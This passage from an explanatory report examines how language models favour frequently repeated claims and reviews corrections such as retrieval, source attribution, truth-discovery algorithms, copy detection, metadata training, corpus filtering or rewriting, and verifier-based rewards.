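On questions with four options, a model that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 3.3 and one that is right 60% of the time gets 1.5, so the stronger model can outvote two of the weaker ones. The researchers estimated each model's accuracy without an answer key, from how its answers related to the others'. With four real models, weighted voting scored 90.37% on the general knowledge test MMLU, compared with 89.32% for majority voting and 91.02% for the best single model. But because the accuracy estimates depend on the other models' answers, models that share a misconception can make one another look more accurate. On questions where at least two of the four models chose the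 same wrong option, weighting raised accuracy only from 17.2% to 24.8%.

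## Which corrections reduce the dependence on frequency?

Taking a majority vote among answers can't remove an error they all share. Penalizing guesses teaches a model to abstain when it is unsure but doesn't supply the correct answer, and reasoning before answering mainly helps the model recall what it has already stored. To answer correctly where the training text is sparse or wrong, a system needs additional information or different training. Developers can give it documents along with the question, tell it who wrote them, change the corpus, or reward answers that pass a test.

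### What retrieval adds

Retrieval is the most direct remedy for low coverage. If a model never learned when a small museum opened, a single page from the museum's website can supply the year. But when the fetched pages disagree, the problem from training recurs on a smaller scale, because some answers appear on more pages than others.

Web searches return a lot of poor evidence. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, collected 15,058 passages through Google searches on 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. Language models rated 75% of the passages as weak and only 9% as strong, meaning that they contained citations, data or expert testimony. (Naphade considered these ratings too subjective to use in the experiments.)

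Naphade then gave models up to ten passages that all opposed their initial answer. The passages either came from different pages or were paraphrases of a single passage.

| Model | Changed its answer after different passages | Changed its answer after paraphrases of one passage |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |

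The models were persuaded more by one passage reworded several times than by independent passages, which should be more persuasive. Quantity may explain part of the difference, since the average question had fewer than five independent passages on each side, while paraphrases can always fill all ten places. With only one or two passages, Llama changed its answer more often when they came from different pages.

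Models changed their answers less often when the prompt already contained one passage for each answer. For Llama, this weakened the effect of paraphrases more than that of different passages, but in smaller models paraphrases sometimes still had the stronger effect. A system can therefore reduce, but not eliminate, the effect of repetition by searching for opposing evidence. It also can't rely on the model to identify which passage influenced its answer. When Naphade asked Llama which passage mattered most and then tested this by removing passages one at a time, Llama was right on only 26% of questions.

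### A government office against an anonymous user

A reader would also want to know who wrote each passage. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested whether 13 open models take this into account. They created 7,440 pairs of tables about invented people, buildings and events. The two tables in a pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and both versions were equally plausible. A model chose between them first without any sources, then with each table attributed to an invented source. The effect of the sources was

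preference = *P*(A, with sources named) − *P*(A, without sources).

Eleven of the 13 models preferred government offices and newspapers to social media users and named individuals. All of them tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers.

The researchers then gave the models one table from a government office and conflicting information from social media that appeared more than once. The second column shows how much further the repeated information moved the models toward the social media answer than a single table from one user did.

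| How the social media answer appeared | Average shift, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 |
| One table attributed to both users | 6.2 |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 |

All 13 models switched to the social media answer when its table appeared twice, even when the same user had supplied both copies. Naming two users as the source of a single table had little effect, and the models still preferred the government office's answer.

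Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Schuster and colleagues did better by fine-tuning a copy of Gemma 3 4B to give the same answers whether or not a table was repeated. The training minimised

*L* = 0.2 × *D*(no repetition) + 0.8 × *D*(repetition),

where *D* measures how far the copy's answer probabilities are from those the original model gave without repetition. Training used newspapers and individuals, and the test used government offices and social media users. Together with a prompt about credibility, the method cut the effect of repetition from 33.2 points to 7.2.

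Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting duplicate tables would have worked just as well in this artificial setting. This is harder with real search results, because two pages that agree may have checked the claim separately. The fine-tuning also keeps the model's original ranking of sources, whether or not that ranking is right. A model that trusted health agencies over two little-known doctors in 1984 would have given the wrong answer about ulcers, no matter how well it ignored repetition.

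### Can models tell a reliable website from a popular one?

Distinguishing a government office from an anonymous user is fairly easy. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) used a harder test, with 132 real news websites whose reliability ratings had been published. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told each model that one of the websites gave a certain figure, and asked again. The figure was either correct or a third, half, double or triple the correct answer.

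The models barely distinguished between the websites. How much a model changed its answer had a correlation of 0.03 with the website's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. When a more reliable and a less reliable website made the same claim, models changed their answers more for the more reliable one only 51–52% of the time. Larger and newer models were better at defending correct answers (GPT-5 kept 92% of them, GPT-3.5 Turbo 58%), but no better at telling websites apart.

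Part of the problem is that models don't use the information they have about sources. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked models to rate each website before answering again, the models' ratings correlated at 0.41 with the published ones. The changes in their answers correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings, but at only 0.09 with the published ones. Asking for a rating makes a model's answers depend more on its own assessment of a source, which is only roughly accurate.

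Telling a model how reliable a source is doesn't solve the problem either. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), a Gemma model and a Qwen model answered four-option questions after reading that a predictor had chosen one of the options. Both became more likely to choose the predicted option when the prompt put the predictor's accuracy at 25%, which is no better than chance, and even at 0%, which means the option is wrong. Merely mentioning an answer seems to have been enough to cause this.

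Assessing documents first may also do little for a system that already answers well. In a preliminary test reported in *ConflictScore* (2026), having a model rate the trustworthiness of the retrieved documents raised a TruthfulQA score from 85.03 to 85.19. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) lists how to choose between conflicting sources as an open question and recommends testing each model with both genuine updates and plausible false ones. A model that accepts every document would score well if it were tested only on genuine updates.

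### Estimating sources and claims together

A program can estimate a source's reliability from the claims the source makes, instead of relying on a model's impressions. A source is probably reliable if its claims are true, and a claim is probably true if reliable sources make it. Neither is known at the start, so the program starts with a guess at one, uses it to estimate the other, and repeats. Computer scientists call this *truth discovery*. An early example is TruthFinder, which Xiaoxin Yin, Jiawei Han and Philip Yu published in 2007.

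Suppose three websites, A, B and C, describe a bridge. A and B state that it opened in 1932, and C denies it. A also states that a Danish engineer designed the bridge, which C denies and B doesn't mention. The program starts with each website's accuracy set to 80% and each claim's probability of being true set to 50%. One round then works as follows, using a simple form of the method in *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015).

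1. If the bridge did open in 1932, A and B are right and C is wrong, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128. If it didn't, the probability of the same statements is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032. The claim is therefore 0.128/(0.128 + 0.032) = 80% likely to be true.
2. The claim about the engineer has one equally trusted website on each side, so it stays at 50%.
3. Each website's new accuracy is the average probability of what it stated. A gets (80% + 50%)/2 = 65%, B gets 80% and C gets (20% + 50%)/2 = 35%.

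With these new accuracies, the probability that the engineer was Danish rises to 0.65²/(0.65² + 0.35²), or 77.5%. A vote would still be tied, but the program now rates A as more accurate than C because A and B gave the same date.

That reasoning fails if B copied the date from A without checking it. Then there are only two independent sources, they disagree about everything, and both claims should stay at 50%. But in its second round, the program puts the 1932 date at 93% and the Danish engineer at 77.5%. If C was right both times, the program has rated the most accurate website the least reliable.

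### Detecting copies by their mistakes

Copying can make reliability weights worse than a plain vote. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) gives an example with five sources that list where five researchers work. The first source has every answer right. The fourth and fifth mostly copy the third, so a majority vote is wrong about three of the five researchers. Weighting the sources by estimated accuracy strengthens these errors, because the third and fourth sources agree with the majority so often that they appear the most accurate.

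One correction is to look for shared mistakes, which are a sign that one source copied another. Suppose two independent websites are each wrong 20% of the time, and every question has ten equally likely wrong answers. They will both give the right answer 64% of the time and the same wrong answer 0.4% of the time (0.2²/10). If one instead copies 80% of its answers from the other, they will both be right 76.8% of the time and give the same wrong answer 16.1% of the time. Copying makes a shared right answer only 1.2 times as likely, but a shared wrong answer about 40 times as likely. A program that has found the probable copies can give them less weight and estimate the truth again.

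But the program needs an estimate of which answers are wrong before it can use them as evidence of copying. It alternates between estimating which answers are wrong and estimating who copied whom, so a bad initial estimate can distort the later ones. In 1984, a program that accepted the majority view of ulcers would have treated agreement that a bacterium caused them as a shared mistake, and might have dismissed independent doctors as copying one another. The program also assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely, so it can mistake a common error for evidence of copying. For example, two people may both think Sydney is the capital of Australia without having copied anyone.

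*Knowledge-Based Trust* applied truth discovery to the web at Google. Software had extracted 2.8 billion simple facts from web pages, but it made far more mistakes than the pages did. In an example from the paper, four pages give Barack Obama's nationality as American and two as Kenyan, yet five extraction programs produce 12 reports of each nationality. The researchers therefore estimated the accuracy of the programs and the pages separately.

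The method scored 119 million pages, and its scores were almost unrelated to PageRank, which measures a page's importance based on links. Of 15 popular gossip websites, 14 ranked in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trustworthiness. The researchers checked 100 websites with high trust scores by hand and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank score above 0.5. So the method can find accurate sources that few people link to, which helps with the long tail. It didn't account for websites that copy their facts from others, because detecting copies among billions of pages was still an unsolved problem.

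### Training with source labels

Pretraining usually discards information about where a document came from. As *The SMeL Test* (2025) points out, a model then has to distinguish sources mainly by style. Developers could keep that information by putting each document's web address at the top.

Source labels could help with the hundred documents from the start of this report, of which 70 gave answer A and 30 gave answer B. Suppose 30 of the hundred came from medical journals, and 25 of those gave B. Without labels, an ideal learner gives B a probability of 30%. If the prompt carries the label for medical journals, the learner gives B a probability of 25/30, or about 83%. The answer still depends on frequency, but only within the labelled group. Somebody has to choose the label, and the method fails if the journals are wrong.

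Labels on training documents affect what models learn. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that adding web addresses improved training for models with up to 8 billion parameters, and that developers could then steer a model by putting a suitable address in the prompt. Scrambled addresses also helped, so the benefit comes mainly from grouping documents by source. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model trained with addresses on 60 billion tokens matched one trained without them on 100 billion. Labels for a page's topic or educational quality did not speed up training in the same way.

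These results concern general performance, but Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, tested something closer to choosing between rival answers. They trained models from scratch on news articles, with or without labels for the web address, country and continent. They then asked questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes census figures, and told the models which country applied. With 3 billion parameters, the model trained with labels shifted appropriately between countries on 24.1% of paired questions, compared with 21.4% for the one trained without them. Every answer in this test is true somewhere, so the small gain shows only that labels can help a model keep local facts apart, which is easier than telling a fact from a falsehood.

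*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) studied whether a model can learn which statements are reliable. The researchers gave famous people random aliases and fine-tuned a model on statements about who each alias stood for, along with questions and answers about the aliases. Statements marked with one random tag always agreed with the answers, and statements marked with another never did. The researchers then trained the model on new statements with the same tags but no questions. The model learned more from the statements whose tag had been reliable before. Because the tags were random, it must have learned which one was reliable from the earlier data.

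The effect was small and became noticeable only in models with at least 1 billion parameters. In one test, the model learned even more from statements with a tag it had never seen, which the researchers couldn't explain. These tags differ from the warnings on false documents described earlier because the model learns what a tag means by comparing the tagged statements with other data. This also limits the method. A tag counts as reliable if its statements agree with the rest of the training data, so the model would treat a journal that published only correct dissent as unreliable.

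### Filtering, repeating and rephrasing

Developers can also change the corpus by filtering out documents that look unreliable or badly written. Suppose 70 pages repeat a myth and 30 correct it, and a filter keeps 10% of the first group and 40% of the second. That leaves 7 pages with the myth and 12 with the correction, so the correction's share rises from 30% to 63%.

The filter helps here because the myth is more common on bad pages than on good ones. It wouldn't have helped with ulcers, since the most respected journals and textbooks gave the wrong cause. Blocking known unreliable websites can also miss most copies of their text, as Waight and colleagues found with Chinese state media.

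Heavy filtering also reduces coverage, mainly of rare facts. If a filter keeps one document in ten without regard to which facts it contains, a fact that appears in a single document has a 90% chance of being lost. The chance is 35% for a fact in ten documents and close to zero for one in a hundred.

Removing duplicates has a similar drawback. It stops a press release on a thousand websites from counting a thousand times, but copies also help a model remember true facts. A developer could instead remove copies of common claims and repeat rare ones. Repeating 1% of a corpus ten times makes the whole only 9% larger. Choosing the 1% is difficult, because a claim with a single source has nothing to confirm it, and repetition would strengthen an error as much as a fact.

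Rephrasing a fact often works better than repeating it word for word, as the experiments with invented capitals and planted false claims showed. A developer who wants a model to use a rare fact should therefore present it in several kinds of document. Rephrasing doesn't check whether the fact is true, though, and Slocum and colleagues used the same technique to teach falsehoods.

### Rewriting the record

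In June 2025, Elon Musk proposed that his company xAI use its Grok model to rewrite the whole body of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors, and then train a new model on the result. His reason was that models trained on uncorrected data learn too much rubbish.

There is a reasonable case for having a strong model rewrite the training corpus. It can compare thousands of documents, detect an impossible date or a wrong calculation, and correct every copy. It could also write down common sense that people leave out, and state a rare fact on more than one page. If the rewriter is more accurate than the average page, the new corpus will contain fewer errors.

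The objection is that a rewrite replaces the judgment of many sources with that of one rewriter. Suppose that most documents are right about 900 of 1,000 questions, and that on each of the other 100, 30% of documents give the true answer. A rewriter that is right about 950 questions changes every document to match its answers. The number of questions with a false majority answer falls from 100 to 50, but on those 50 the true answer disappears from the corpus. A later model could not recover it by weighing the sources, since all the documents would give the rewriter's answer, and their number would not indicate how strong the evidence was.

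The rewriter learned from the old corpus, so it would probably make mistakes where most of that corpus was wrong, and might delete the few documents that were right. In 1984 it could have rewritten Marshall and Warren's papers to match the mistaken consensus of the time. Whoever controls the rewriter could also use it to remove criticism or favour one side of a political dispute, much as censors do.

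A more cautious developer could keep the original documents and add the model's corrections as separate, labelled documents with links to the evidence. This would preserve minority views and let others check the changes, but the errors Musk wanted to remove would stay in the training data.

### Rewarding answers that pass a check

Some questions have a test that doesn't depend on what anybody has written. Running a program shows whether it produces the right output, and a proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. Developers can have a model attempt a problem many times, run the test on each attempt, and train the model to make the successful ones more likely.

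A common form of this training balances the reward against staying close to the original model. Its ideal result is

*P*_new(*y*) ∝ *P*_old(*y*) × e^(*r*(*y*)/β),

where *r*(*y*) is the reward for answer *y* and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its old behaviour. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 5% of the time and a popular wrong one 95% of the time. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and β is 0.2, training multiplies the odds of the correct answer by e⁵, or about 148. Its probability rises from 5% to 89%. A majority vote among the same model's answers would almost always have chosen the wrong one.

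The old frequencies still matter, because the model has to find a correct answer before training can reward it. At a 5% success rate, 16 attempts include at least one correct answer 56% of the time, but at 0.1% they do so only 1.6% of the time. The result also depends on the test. If human raters share the misconception and reward the wrong answer, then under the same formula training raises that answer's probability from 95% to 99.96%.

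In mathematics, models can go far beyond the answers people have already written. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) reports that on 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A version in the proof-checking language Lean followed the next day. The result also settles two other central conjectures, including the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, which concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle.

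On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The question was whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than {0} and the whole space, into itself. Such a Hilbert space has infinitely many independent directions, which can be listed one by one. The paper proves that the answer is no by constructing an operator with no such subspace. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal Anthropic model found the argument, the company's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

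No training document contained either proof, so the models couldn't have produced them by repeating the most common answer. Even if every existing paper had guessed that the answer to the subspace question was yes, the counterexample would still be valid. These results don't show how much the rewards from checkers contributed, because the models also learned a great deal from human mathematics. They do show that a system can establish something new when the standard of success is a valid argument. However, a proof checker can't confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, so people still have to read the definitions.

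### Questions that have no proof checker

Software tests cover only the cases somebody thought to include. Outside mathematics and programming, checks are often slow, expensive or incomplete. A forecast can't be scored until the event has happened, and archival records may show when a museum opened. A trial of antibiotics could show whether bacteria caused ulcers, but it takes many patients and a long time.

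Training needs far more checks than that. Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Beyond Math and Code* that even a small run of 100 updates could require 24,000 judgements of individual sentences. Developers often use another language model as the judge, but it may have learned from the same text and share the first model's errors.

Fan and colleagues tried a signal that takes less computation and comes straight from frequency. A small program picks out the subject and object of each sentence a model writes, and an index counts how often the two appear near each other in Wikipedia. The sentence loses 0.2 points if they never do and gains 0.1 if they do so at least 20 times. A separate reward depends on whether the final answer matches a known correct one.

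The counts do carry information. When the researchers checked 700 sentences by hand, 24% of those with a count of zero were correct, compared with 81% of those with a count of 20 or more. Training with both rewards improved all six models on all five sets of factual questions. For one small Llama model, removing the frequency reward lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA from 46.8% to 40.5%, so frequency helped even on questions about popular misconceptions. One likely reason is that the counts came from Wikipedia, whose editors have already removed many myths.

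But this method rewards frequent co-occurrence, whose influence the other corrections try to reduce. A sentence that names Toronto as Canada's capital could earn the bonus because the two names often appear together, while a true sentence about an obscure person could lose points. Fan and colleagues acknowledge both problems and rely on the reward for correct answers to offset them. Accuracy rose by an average of 12.3 percentage points on questions about the most popular quarter of subjects and 7.0 points on those about the least popular quarter.

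That safeguard requires someone to write an answer key. Historians can consult records to supply the date of a battle, but in an unresolved dispute about what caused the war, they would have to choose a side, and training would then teach the model to agree with them.
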